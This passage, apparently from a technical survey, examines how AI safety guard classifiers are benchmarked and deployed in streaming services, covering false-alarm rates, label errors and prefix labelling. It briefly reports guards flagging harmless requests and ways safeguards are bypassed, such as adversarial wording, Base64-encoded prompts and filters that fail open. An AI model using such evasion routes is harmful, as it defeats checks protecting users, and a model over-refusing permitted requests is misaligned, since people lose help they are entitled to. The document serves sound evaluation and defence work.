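If 1% of harmless traffic resembles the contrast set, and the guard flags 23% of that traffic and 0.1% of the rest, the overall false alarm rate is about 0.33%. If the share is 10%, as it might be for a service used by security researchers, the rate is about 2.4%. Operators can measure this share, *h*, only on their own traffic, because the benchmark gives only the 23% figure.

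Testing a guard on ordinary requests can show how often it interrupts people who ask about recipes or spreadsheets. A low rate on these requests is only weak evidence that the guard rarely interrupts users who ask about medicines, weapons in fiction or computer security. The guard could block most of those users' requests without changing the average much.

Real traffic contains easy and hard cases in the proportions that users produced, so a benchmark drawn from it gives the closest estimate of the rate an operator needs. ToxicChat's prompts come from an online demo of Vicuna, an early open chat model, and 13% of those in the test set are harmful. On the counts above, WildGuard's F1 of 70.8 means that it flagged about 12% of the harmless prompts if it caught every harmful one, and fewer if it missed any. A bank's customers would ask different things from the people who tried a research demo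 in 2023, so the bank's rate could differ.

Filtering real traffic can also make it easier for a guard to classify. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its safe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, but used only those that WildChat's creators had labelled safe. This excluded any harmless prompts that had been wrongly labelled unsafe, which are likely to be the ones another guard would also flag by mistake.

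### Wrong and disputed labels

Some of a guard's measured errors are actually errors in the benchmark's labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a review of 1,420 items on which the developers' guard disagreed with the labels of their English-language benchmark. They judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless texts, such as obvious exaggeration or requests to paraphrase a sentence, but that only 3% of the apparent false alarms had wrong labels.

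Corrections on this scale could greatly change a miss rate. Suppose a guard misses 100 of 1,000 items that a benchmark labels harmful, a miss rate of 10%. If 77 of the 100 missed items are actually harmless, the guard missed 23 of 923 harmful items, or 2.5%.

However, this kind of review can only improve the guard's reported rates. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so they never checked the 900 items labeled harmful that the guard also flagged. If 40 of those were harmless, the review missed 40 false alarms. A fair review would also check a random sample of the items where the guard and the label agree.

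*GLiGuard* (2026), by contrast, describes a notable portion of its guard's false positives as defensible flags on items with debatable labels, and concludes that the true false-alarm rate is lower than the measured one. The two papers may differ because they used different benchmarks or because their developers disagreed about borderline content. Both guards' developers also decided for themselves whether their guard's errors were real.

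How reviewers select items also affects which errors they find. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that an audit changed 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails, a large human-labelled set of model responses, and 14.44% in ToxicChat. All three human auditors had to agree on each change. But the audit focused on items that the benchmark had labelled safe and the paper's own guard had flagged. It therefore could not find harmless text labelled as harmful, which made up most of the apparent misses in *HaloGuard 1.0*.

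Relabelling a whole dataset avoids this problem, though it introduces others. In *Protect* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro relabelled 48,218 items and disagreed with 20.9% of the original labels. The developers checked samples of its proposed changes, but a disagreement alone does not show whether the model or the original annotator was right. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined items from nine safety datasets and had three models label each item. The models agreed on 20,133 items, and the remaining 12,327, or 38%, went to human judges. The 38% figure overstates disagreement about whether items were safe, because the models also had to agree on the category of harm.

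Some benchmarks reduce or record disagreement among annotators. Inan and colleagues report that ToxicChat's toxicity label required at least three annotators to agree. WildGuardTest includes agreement scores, which researchers could use to report error rates separately for clear and disputed items.

Wrong labels matter most when the false-positive rate is low. Let *e* be the share of "harmless" test items that are really harmful. With *D* and *F* as before,

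measured false-positive rate = (1 − *e*)*F* + *eD*.

If 1% of the items labeled harmless in a benchmark are really harmful, a guard with a detection rate of 95% and a true false-positive rate of 0.05% would have a measured false-positive rate of about 1%, twenty times the true rate. Nearly all its apparent false alarms would be correct flags. A benchmark with this many wrong labels can't be used to distinguish an excellent guard from a good one, however many items it has.

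Wrong labels in a guard's training data can affect its reported rates much less than wrong labels in the benchmark. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier lost about 0.8 points of F1 for each 10% of training labels corrupted, and scored 80.56 with 30% corrupted. Random errors can partly cancel out in training, but an error in a test label directly affects the reported rate.

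### Overlap between training and test data

If a guard has trained on the test items, its score partly measures memorization. Overlap is less obvious when developers train on one part of a dataset and test on another. The test items are new to the guard, but the same kind of annotators labelled them under the same policy as the training items, so the guard has learned how those annotators label borderline cases.

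Guards are often trained and tested on the same datasets, and researchers often disclose this. *ThinkGuard* (2025) names BeaverTails, which is also a standard test set, as the main training source for its guard. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained StreamGuard on the training portions of four datasets, including BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and used the test portions of the same datasets in their evaluation. They kept the two portions separate, so the test is valid for text like the training data. It is weaker evidence of how the guard would perform on a service with different users and a different policy.

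Guards often do well on benchmarks from their own developers. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, NVIDIA's NemoGuard has the highest score on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 for both prompts and responses, although its overall averages are not the highest. WildGuard has the highest score, 94.7, on XSTest-Resp, which WildGuard's creators prepared. These results do not prove that the guards saw test items in training, because a guard would also do well if it shared the benchmark's safety policy or was good at that kind of text.

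Overlap can also be hard to see from dataset names. *AprielGuard* describes SafeRLHF as a sibling project of BeaverTails, so training a guard on one may expose it to examples like those in the other. Many developers also use private training data, which outsiders cannot check. An operator can avoid the problem by testing on recent examples from its own service that no developer has seen.

### How many items the test contains

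Small test sets make differences between low false-positive rates unreliable. Kavumba and colleagues report that StreamGuard 8B flagged 4.5% of the harmless responses in XSTest-Resp, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode flagged 4.6%. The set probably has about 368 harmless responses, because the rates they give for Qwen3Guard models (4.6%, 4.9%, 5.4% and 7.1%) match 17, 18, 20 and 26 false alarms out of 368.

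With 368 responses, a single response changes the rate by 0.27 percentage points, more than the gap between the two guards. StreamGuard's rate is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between runs. A guard that flags 17 of the 368 responses has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.9% to 7.3%. The result is not evidence that either guard raises fewer false alarms than the other.

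In the same comparison, Qwen3Guard 8B has a higher false-positive rate in loose mode (5.4%) than in strict mode (4.6%), although strict mode should flag everything that loose mode flags and more. The difference is only three responses, but small samples cannot explain it. It suggests a mistake in the set-up or in the labels of the two rows.

When two guards have judged the same items, counting the items on which they disagree gives a more precise comparison than their overall rates do. Suppose one guard flags 17 harmless responses and another flags the same 17 plus nine more. The second very probably has the higher false-alarm rate. If the two guards had flagged entirely different responses, the same gap of nine could easily be due to chance. A reader can't tell which case applies from the two percentages alone.

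When a guard raises no false alarms in a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its true false-alarm rate. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of no false alarms in *n* independent items is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This probability falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. With 3,000 items, the limit is 0.1%.

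| Test set | Harmless items | Effect of one false alarm on the rate | Upper limit if there are no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis prompts | 126 | 0.79 points | 2.4% |
| XSTest prompts | 250 | 0.40 points | 1.2% |
| XSTest-Resp | about 368 | 0.27 points | 0.8% |
| ToxicChat prompts | 2,491 | 0.04 points | 0.12% |

None of these sets could confirm a rate of 0.05%, even with a perfect result.

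The same rule applies to label checks. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people reviewed 128 items from a training set for guards. One reviewer agreed with every label, and the other disagreed with one. Even if no label in the sample was wrong, up to about 2.3% of labels in the full set could be wrong.

The rule assumes that the items are independent. If a model writes ten versions of the same question, a guard that passes one will probably pass the others, so the ten versions provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions would. This matters for large synthetic benchmarks such as POLY-GUARD, whose more than 100,000 items come from just over 1,000 rules.

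### The same guards in different fields

Kang and colleagues built POLY-GUARD (unrelated to the guard PolyGuard) to measure how guard performance varies between fields. They collected more than 150 policy documents from sources such as social media companies, financial regulators and bar associations, and extracted the rules. Each harmful text breaks one of these rules. The texts are statements, requests and conversations.

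The table shows miss rates for four of the 19 guards. Messaging covers platforms such as Instagram and X.

| Guard | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.9% | 22.9% | 36.2% | 49.7% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 18.4% | 14.0% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.2% | 39.4% | 34.2% | 71.0% | 24.1% |
| Azure Content Safety | 87.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

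WildGuard has a lower miss rate than Granite Guardian in messaging but a higher one in the other four fields. Azure's figures look very poor partly because its policy differs from the benchmark's. A service built to detect hate, violence and sexual content is not meant to flag a polite request for help with insider trading. The result still matters to a bank that expected the service to catch such requests.

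False-positive rates vary at least as much. The benchmark has about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so the false-positive rate *F* can be estimated from the F1 score and the detection rate *D* as *F* = 2*D*/F1 − *D* − 1. This gives about 4% in finance and 48% in messaging for Granite Guardian 3B, and about 1% and 39% for WildGuard. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over categories. For one guard, the formula gives impossible values in code and cybersecurity.

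Some of the apparent false alarms in messaging may also be correct flags. A model produced the texts labeled harmless by editing harmful ones, and if an edit left the harm in place, flagging the text would still count as a false alarm.

Deliberate attacks changed the results again. Kang and colleagues took harmful texts that five of the strongest guards had all caught and added wording designed to get them past a guard. WildGuard then missed 19.8% of the texts on average, and Granite Guardian 5B missed 92.8%. Without the attacks, Granite Guardian 5B had a higher F1 score than WildGuard in seven of the twelve areas tested.

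### Prompts, reasoning and responses in TRACE

Rates also depend on which part of an exchange the guard judges. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses. A reasoning trace is the text some models write to work through a problem before they answer, and it can contain harmful detail even when the final response is a refusal.

TRACE has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a benchmark with nine risk categories and ten attack methods. Four models wrote traces and responses. Two were ordinary models, and two were copies edited to suppress refusals so that the set would contain enough harmful text. Three larger models then labelled everything by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where the models could not support their verdict with an exact quotation. About 46% of the traces and 45% of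 the responses were unsafe.

The average F1 score was 75.8 for prompts, 70.5 for responses and 66.3 for traces. Some of the drop from prompts would occur at fixed error rates, because a smaller share of the responses and traces is harmful. The published error rates for the most balanced guards are easier to interpret:

| Guard | Text judged | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | Prompts | 9.1% | 9.6% |
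| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Final responses | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Reasoning traces | 15.8% | 13.7% |

These are the best-balanced results in the test, but YuFeng-XGuard flagged about one in seven harmless responses. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question about investment products as a request for unqualified financial advice. "Inappropriate suggestions" on finance, medicine and law are among the benchmark's risk categories, and their boundaries are hard to draw.

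In Safety-Flag, ShieldGemma 9B raised few false alarms but missed half of the harmful content. In TRACE, the pattern reverses, and its false-positive rate is much higher than its miss rate. Its F1 score on TRACE prompts is 60.5, while a guard that flagged every prompt would score about 70. Different content could explain some of the reversal, but a score below that baseline suggests that the instructions or the threshold did not suit the model. A benchmark result therefore reflects both the guard and how the researchers ran it.

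Average rates also hide how poorly a guard does on particular attacks. Some TRACE prompts are encoded, for example in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. PolyGuard 8B had an F1 score of 91.2 on all prompts and 4.6 on the encoded ones. A benchmark without encoded prompts would not reveal this weakness, and one with many of them would give the guard a much lower overall score.

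Two features of TRACE could favour certain guards. Alibaba trained the Octopus guard on 200,000 examples from S-Eval, so it may have seen some of TRACE's unsafe prompts. One of the three models that supplied the labels belongs to the Qwen family, as do the base models of PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard. If related models make similar judgements about borderline text, these two guards would agree with the labels more often. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain in the labels and call for larger human checks.

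### What a report needs to state

For readers to compare two sets of rates, each report has to give enough detail for someone else to run the same test:

- **The policy and label rules.** For ToxicChat, for example, *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* states that a prompt is harmful if it has either a toxicity label or a jailbreak label, a jailbreak being an attempt to get around a model's safeguards.
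- **The exact data.** This means the version and split, whether the researchers used all of it, and the number of harmful and harmless items. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it ran one test set in full where an earlier paper had used a subset.
- **The source of the harmless items.** Rates on ordinary requests, contrast sets and real traffic should appear separately, because a combined rate depends on how many of each the researchers included.
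- **The labels.** Readers need to know who assigned them, how often annotators disagreed, and whether anyone changed them after seeing the guard's verdicts.
- **The training data.** The report should name any training source related to the test set, including other portions of the same dataset.
- **The guard's settings.** These include the instructions, the threshold or mode, and the data used to choose them. *FanarGuard* gives results both at a fixed midpoint threshold and at thresholds chosen during tuning, which lets readers see how much the tuning helped.
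- **The counts.** "17 of 368 harmless responses" allows a reader to calculate the rate and its margin of error, while "4.6%" gives only the rate.

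## Checking a response while it is being written

When a service streams its answers, the operator has to decide whether to hold text until the guard has checked it or show it immediately. Kavumba and colleagues describe this as a choice between added delay and an exposure window, a period in which unsafe text may already be visible to the user. The choice also determines whether a false alarm blocks an answer before the user sees it or cuts it off after the user has started reading.

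### What the user has seen when a flag comes

A service can hold the whole response until the guard has checked it, hold each chunk until the guard has checked that chunk, or show text immediately while the guard checks it in parallel.

Suppose a chat model writes a 300-token answer about household cleaners at 40 tokens a second and mentions a toxic gas at token 120. The guard checks chunks of 50 tokens, takes a tenth of a second per check, and flags any text that contains the mention of the gas.

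If the service holds the whole response until it has been checked, the model finishes after 7.5 seconds and the flag comes at 7.6 seconds, before the user has seen any of the response. A response that passed the check would also take 7.6 seconds to appear.

If the service holds each chunk until the guard has checked it, the guard passes tokens 1 to 50 and tokens 51 to 100, and the service releases them. The model finishes the third chunk, which mentions the gas, after 3.75 seconds. The guard flags it at 3.85 seconds, so the user sees only the first 100 tokens, which don't mention the gas.

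If the service shows text as soon as it is generated, the flag also comes at 3.85 seconds, but 154 tokens are already on the screen, including the passage about the gas. Most people read about four words a second, so someone reading from the top would probably not have reached that passage. They might have skimmed ahead, though, and any program that received the stream would have a copy.

### What NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon offer

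NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to chat systems, holds the whole response until it has been checked, unless the developer turns streaming on. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, the toolkit then checks the response in chunks of 200 tokens by default, carrying over 50 tokens from one chunk to the next. It also sends text to the user before checking it, unless the developer changes the "stream_first" setting.

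NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* claims that checking each chunk ensures that partial outputs do not expose unsafe content. This can be true only when the "stream_first" setting is off. The same post acknowledges that objectionable text might already have reached the user when a check fails, and leaves the application to handle that text.

By default, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service holds each chunk of text until it has been checked. *Content streaming* describes an alternative, the asynchronous filter, which sends each token immediately and checks the text in parallel. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the text that breaks the policy (about 250 tokens, at the English average of roughly four characters per token). In the example, the gas comes up at about character 480 of a 1,200-character answer, so the whole answer could be on the screen before the signal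 arrived.

In Microsoft's sample output, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model begins to write them. The filter then stops the stream with a result that covers characters 65 to 1,056, counting from the start of the prompt. In another sample, the last filter results arrive after the message that marks the end of the answer. An application that stops reading the stream at that message would miss any flag that arrives later.

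Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, if the application can remove text that it has already displayed. Text that is flagged late might not qualify for the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims.

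Any customer can now choose the asynchronous filter, which Microsoft's *Content filtering* listed in October 2024 as a preview for approved customers. Some developers may choose it only for speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, responds to complaints that Azure's text arrives slowly and "in big chunks" with a solution from some users, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. The switch makes the text flow smoothly, but it also lets users see text that the filter has not yet checked.

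Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers the same two modes. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode holds one or more chunks until the scan finishes. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem. Asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, presumably because the user may already have received it.

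| Product | Default | Alternative | Stated size or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Hold the whole response | Turn streaming on, then show text at once or hold chunks | 200 tokens per chunk, with 50 tokens of overlap |
| Azure OpenAI | Hold chunks | Show text at once | Asynchronous signal within about 1,000 characters |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Hold chunks | Show text at once | For Bedrock agents, a check every 50 characters |

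AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a checking interval of 50 characters for Bedrock agents, which are assistants that developers build on Amazon's service. At four characters per token, the guard would check a 300-token answer about 24 times, while NeMo Guardrails would check it about twice.

### Chunk size and context

Chunk size affects how soon text appears, how much of it the user has seen when the guard flags it, and how often the guard runs. The table shows these effects for three chunk sizes on the same 300-token answer.

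| Chunk size | Checks for the full answer | First text, if the service holds chunks | Seen at the flag, if the service holds chunks | Seen at the flag, if it shows text at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 30 | 0.35 seconds | 110 tokens | 124 tokens |
| 50 tokens | 6 | 1.35 seconds | 100 tokens | 154 tokens |
| 200 tokens | 2 | 5.1 seconds | None | 204 tokens |

If a service checks each chunk before showing it, larger chunks make the user wait longer for the first text. If it shows text immediately and checks it afterwards, chunk size doesn't affect that wait, but larger chunks leave unsafe text on the screen for longer. Operators who show text immediately therefore have a stronger reason to choose small chunks.

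Small chunks give the guard less text to judge by. OpenAI warns developers that partial completions may be harder to evaluate. NVIDIA's post recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. It says 128-token chunks reduce delay but may miss violations that span two chunks.

Overlap between chunks reduces this problem. Suppose one chunk ends with "Bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas" and the next begins with advice on where to release it. A guard that checks only the second chunk might fail to identify "it" as the toxic gas. Carrying over 50 tokens from the first chunk includes both halves of the instruction in the guard's input.

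Overlap is less useful against false alarms. If the second chunk begins "so never use them in the same bucket", the carried-over text helps the guard pass that chunk, but the guard has already checked the chunk that ended with "toxic gas". If it flagged that chunk, the answer stopped before the guard could check the warning. A fifty-token overlap also covers only two or three sentences, so it would leave out a heading such as "Mistakes to avoid" 80 tokens earlier.

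Another option is to give the guard everything written so far at each check, as *SentGuard* does. The guard then has all the context available, but it may reread the same text many times. If it started from the beginning at each check, it would read 1,360 tokens in total for a 160-token response split into 16 equal chunks. A guard built for streaming can avoid this by processing each new token as it arrives. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes one that rates every response token separately.

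Some systems wait for a second flag before they act. Kavumba and colleagues count a response as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, a rule they took from Qwen3Guard's streaming version. Their guard judges every token, so the rule delays action by one token. If a guard instead checked chunks of 50 tokens and first flagged the chunk ending at token 150, it could not confirm the flag until token 200. A service that held chunks back before showing them would have to hold two at a time to keep the flagged text off the screen.

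### How much delay the checks add

A simple way to check held chunks is to pause the chat model while the guard runs. SentGuard, published in June 2026, avoids the pause by keeping the display one sentence behind the model. The model writes each sentence into a hidden buffer, and while it writes the next one, the guard checks the text so far. The service releases the buffered sentence if the text passes, and can stop before the user sees that sentence if the guard flags the text.

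To estimate the delay, the SentGuard team replayed test responses in a simulation. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds (ms). Let *n* be the number of chunks, *c* the time for one check and *w* the time the model takes to write one chunk. Then, approximately,

delay with pauses = *nc*

delay with overlapping checks = *c* + (*n* − 1) × max(0, *c* − *w*).

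If the model pauses writing during each check, the total delay is 16 × 36 ms, or 576 ms. At 40 tokens a second, a 160-token response takes four seconds to write, and the checks add about 14% to that time. At 160 tokens a second, the same response takes one second, and the checks add about 58%.

With overlapping checks, the delay was 36 ms at every speed from 20 to 160 tokens a second. Even at 160, the model takes 62.5 ms to write ten tokens, so each check finishes before the next chunk does. Only the last check adds delay, because the model has nothing left to write during that check. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in about 31 ms and has to wait about 5 ms for each check. The formula gives a total delay of about 107 ms, close to the 102.5 ms in the simulation.

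Checking the whole response once at the end also adds 36 ms, but at 40 tokens a second the user would see nothing for the four seconds the model takes to write it. The figures for overlapping checks likewise measure the delay at the end of the answer, not at the start. At 20 tokens a second, the first ten-token chunk appears after about 536 ms, while an unguarded stream would show its first token after 50 ms. After that, text arrives a sentence at a time.

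The advantage of overlapping depends on the guard staying fast. If heavy traffic slowed each check to 100 ms, the delay at 160 tokens a second would rise from 36 ms to about 660 ms. A guard that judges every token has even less time, just 25 ms per token at 40 tokens a second, so 36 ms checks would fall steadily behind.

Early checks can also save computation, because the model stops writing once the guard flags a response. On average, SentGuard first flagged unsafe responses after 27% of the tokens on BeaverTails and after 5% on WildGuardTest, where the unsafe responses are longer. Stopping there saved about 64 tokens per unsafe response on BeaverTails and 451 on WildGuardTest. But these savings apply only to unsafe responses, while the guard has to check every response. If one response in a thousand is unsafe, saving 451 tokens on each unsafe response averages less than half a token per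 response checked. And if the flag is a false alarm, the service may have to generate the answer again.

A check may also fail to finish. According to Microsoft's documentation from October 2024, if the Azure filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and an error in the response is the only sign. Harmful text would therefore get through during an outage. Mozilla.ai's software for Qwen3Guard instead treats the text as invalid if the guard returns no usable rating, so an outage would block harmless text too.

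### What the service does after a flag

The simplest action is to stop the answer and tell the user. In the example, a service that held chunks would show 100 tokens followed by a notice. The guard usually sends only a signal, which the application has to turn into a message the user can understand. Azure ends the stream with the reason "content_filter", and NeMo Guardrails sends an error object with the code "content_blocked".

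In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* stated that refusals came with no message, so developers had to write their own. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now describes refusals that name the policy area, such as cyber or biological harm, and include a short explanation that the application can display. These refusals count as successful responses, so Anthropic warns that developers who monitor only error rates will miss them. A sudden increase in false alarms could therefore go unnoticed until users complained.

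A service can also delete text it has already shown. Microsoft recommends this for applications that use the asynchronous filter, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output after a refusal. The application has to delete the text itself, because neither company can remove it from a screen that someone else's software controls. The application can then replace the text with a refusal, so the user sees a complete reply instead of half an answer.

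A less abrupt option is to roll back and regenerate. The service removes the flagged sentence and has the model write a different continuation from an earlier point. With a buffer like SentGuard's, the user might notice only a short pause, because the flagged sentence never reached the screen. If the service shows text immediately, the user would see the sentence disappear and another replace it.

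After a refusal, Anthropic also requires developers to remove or rephrase the turn that led to it, or clear the conversation history, because the classifiers will otherwise keep triggering refusals. If the classifiers wrongly flagged a question about cleaning products, leaving that question in the history could block harmless follow-up questions too.

The service can also hand the request to another model. When Anthropic introduced automatic fallback in June 2026, its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* listed a single route, from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* now lists more routes, from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and from Sonnet 5.5 to Sonnet 5. The developer can name the fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of harm the classifier reported.

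If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the text already sent stays valid and the fallback model continues from it. A marker in the stream shows where the switch happened. If the developer did not ask for streaming, the fallback model starts over without the partial answer. In both cases the user doesn't see any text deleted, though a streamed answer may change in style or quality partway through.

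After a refusal, Anthropic sends later turns in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as those requests also allow fallback. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably refuse again. After a false alarm, however, the fallback model may also answer questions that the classifier would not have flagged.

Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to expect frequent handovers on cybersecurity tasks, even though the models can help with routine ones. Anyone who tests these models needs to know which model wrote each response, since a score for Fable 5 could otherwise include answers from Opus 4.8. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore records the model behind each one.

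Late flags also cost developers money. If Anthropic's classifier refuses partway through an answer, the developer pays for the prompt and all the text already streamed, whatever the type of harm. If it refuses before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for refusals about biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning, because it measured few false positives in those areas as of September 2026. It does not charge for early refusals about cybersecurity or general harms.

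A false alarm about cybersecurity would therefore cost the developer nothing if it came before the first token, but at token 120 the developer would pay for the prompt and 120 tokens of output. If another model then took over, the developer would pay for that model's attempt as well. Microsoft also charges for everything the model wrote before the filter stopped it. When Azure holds back output in chunks, this includes the blocked chunk, which the user never saw.

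## When a flag on an unfinished response counts as false

Suppose a guard stops an answer about household cleaners after the words "Bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas". Whether this is a false alarm depends on the correct label for those nine words, and researchers define that label in three ways:

- By the finished response, a prefix is unsafe if the complete response is unsafe.
- By the boundary, a prefix is unsafe if the text so far already breaks the policy.
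- By forecast, a prefix gets a score for how harmful its likely continuations would be on average.

### The case for each definition

Labels for finished responses are the easiest to get, because safety datasets already contain them. Operators also want to know whether the guard stopped an answer that the user should have received, and these labels let them check. The streaming false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that a guard flags at any point during generation, uses these labels. According to Kavumba and colleagues, Anthropic also trains its Constitutional Classifiers on them, giving each prefix the label of the complete response.

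Harmful and harmless responses often begin with the same words. Kavumba and colleagues object to labeling each prefix by how the full response turns out, because this marks openings such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful response. The objection is weaker for training than for testing. A large training set contains "The" with both labels, so the score that minimizes the training loss is the share of responses beginning with "The" that turned out harmful, which is a forecast. In a test, each prefix has only one label, so a guard that flags "The" is counted as correct if the response turns out harmful.

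The boundary definition depends only on text the model has already written, so a reviewer can check a flag by reading that text, and the guard does not stop an answer for something the model might have written next. But people disagree about where a response becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cites low agreement between annotators on individual tokens. A flag at the boundary can also come too late if the service shows text immediately.

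A forecast lets the guard act before any harmful text appears. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but would usually lead to some. A forecast also estimates the probability of harm, which an operator can compare with a threshold chosen by weighing false alarms against misses. But a guard that acts on forecasts will stop some responses that would have been harmless. If 70% of the continuations of a prefix are harmful, a guard that always stops there will be wrong 30% of the time, judged by the finished responses.

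### Three difficult prefixes

The definitions give different results for responses that change direction. Suppose a user asks how to gas a room, and the chat model starts to give usable instructions, then stops and refuses. An annotator who reads the whole response might label it safe because it ends in a refusal, which would make a flag on the opening a false alarm. Under the boundary definition, the flag is correct because the response already contained the instructions. A forecast would also support the flag if most continuations carried on with the instructions, even though this one did not.

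An answer can also quote something harmful and then condemn it. For example, a history answer might open with a line from a racist pamphlet and then explain the damage the pamphlet did. The finished response is safe, so a flag on the quotation is false. Under the boundary definition, whether the flag is false depends on whether the words before the quotation make its purpose clear. The forecast of harm would probably be low, since most answers to a history question would go on to criticize the pamphlet.

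A harmful answer can begin with harmless words, such as "There are a few things to know first". A flag on these words is correct if judged by the finished response, but a false alarm by the boundary definition. The forecast of harm depends on the prompt, and would be high after a request for help with gassing a room but low after a question about cleaning a bath.

| Prefix | Finished response | Boundary | Forecast |
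|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening before a refusal | Flag probably false | Flag correct | Flag correct if most continuations are harmful |
| Quotation before its condemnation | Flag false | Depends on the words before the quotation | Flag probably false |
| Harmless opening of a harmful answer | Flag correct | Flag false | Depends on the prompt |

The same guard can therefore have more or fewer false alarms depending on the definition. Suppose a guard flags 100 responses. In 70 of them, harmful text has already appeared. Another 20 are harmful responses that the guard stopped during a harmless opening, and the last 10 are harmless throughout. The guard raised 10 false alarms under the finished-response definition and 30 under the boundary definition.

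### Stopped responses have no ending to check

Once the guard in a live service stops an answer, the chat model writes nothing more, so the operator's logs contain the flagged prefix but not the ending that would have shown whether the flag was necessary. Reviewers who read only the prefix have to apply the boundary definition or guess.

To measure false alarms by the finished-response definition, an operator could let the chat model finish a sample of flagged responses out of the user's sight, then label the complete texts. Chat models usually choose tokens partly at random, so one ending is weak evidence about the prefix. Having the model continue each flagged prefix many times would show how often that prefix leads to harm. Benchmarks have no missing endings because they replay complete responses.

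### How Qwen3Guard-Stream learns a boundary

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, needs a label for every token, but most training data label only whole responses. The Qwen team therefore built a process that looks for the boundary automatically:

1. It takes a response already labelled unsafe or controversial and cuts it after each token to make a series of prefixes.
2. Several language models write continuations of each prefix.
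3. The generative version of Qwen3Guard judges each completed text. A prefix meets the test if the guard calls at least 85% of its completed texts unsafe or controversial.
4. A larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the prefix alone and judges whether it is unsafe as it stands.
5. The first token at which both tests find the prefix unsafe becomes the boundary. That token and all later ones take the response's label, while the earlier ones count as safe.

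With 20 continuations, for example, at least 17 would have to be unsafe or controversial. The Qwen team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

The judge that reads only the prefix corrects a bias in the continuations. After a request for help with gassing a room, models may write harmful continuations regardless of the last token. A prefix such as "There are a few things to know first" might then meet the 85% test even though its words are harmless, so without the judge the boundary would often fall too early.

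The 85% test can correct the opposite mistake. If the judge labels a racist quotation unsafe but most continuations condemn it, the prefix fails the 85% test and the boundary does not fall there. The label therefore depends on likely continuations as well as the text so far.

This process looks for a boundary only in responses already labeled unsafe or controversial. If annotators label a response safe because it ends in a refusal, its harmful opening presumably enters the training data as safe text.

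The trained guard is somewhat less accurate because it works with partial text. Its F1 scores average about two points below those of the generative version, which reads the whole response.

### How StreamGuard learns a forecast

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues published in April 2026, uses sampled continuations too, but it keeps their average score instead of looking for a boundary. Let *x* be the user's prompt and *J* the judge's score for a completed response, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful. The target for each prefix is

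*V*(*x*, prefix) = E[*J*(*x*, prefix + continuation)],

where E means the average over likely continuations. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the researchers sampled 16 continuations for each prefix, four from each of four models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode scored the completed responses. If it gave 12 of the 16 a score of 1 and the rest 0, the target would be 0.75. For the last token of a response there is nothing left to forecast, so the target is the dataset's own label.

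Sampling at every token of a long response takes a lot of compute and turned out to be unnecessary. When the researchers varied how many prefixes received targets, streaming performance changed little. Each target is attached to a piece of text rather than a token number, so models that tokenize text differently can be trained on the same data.

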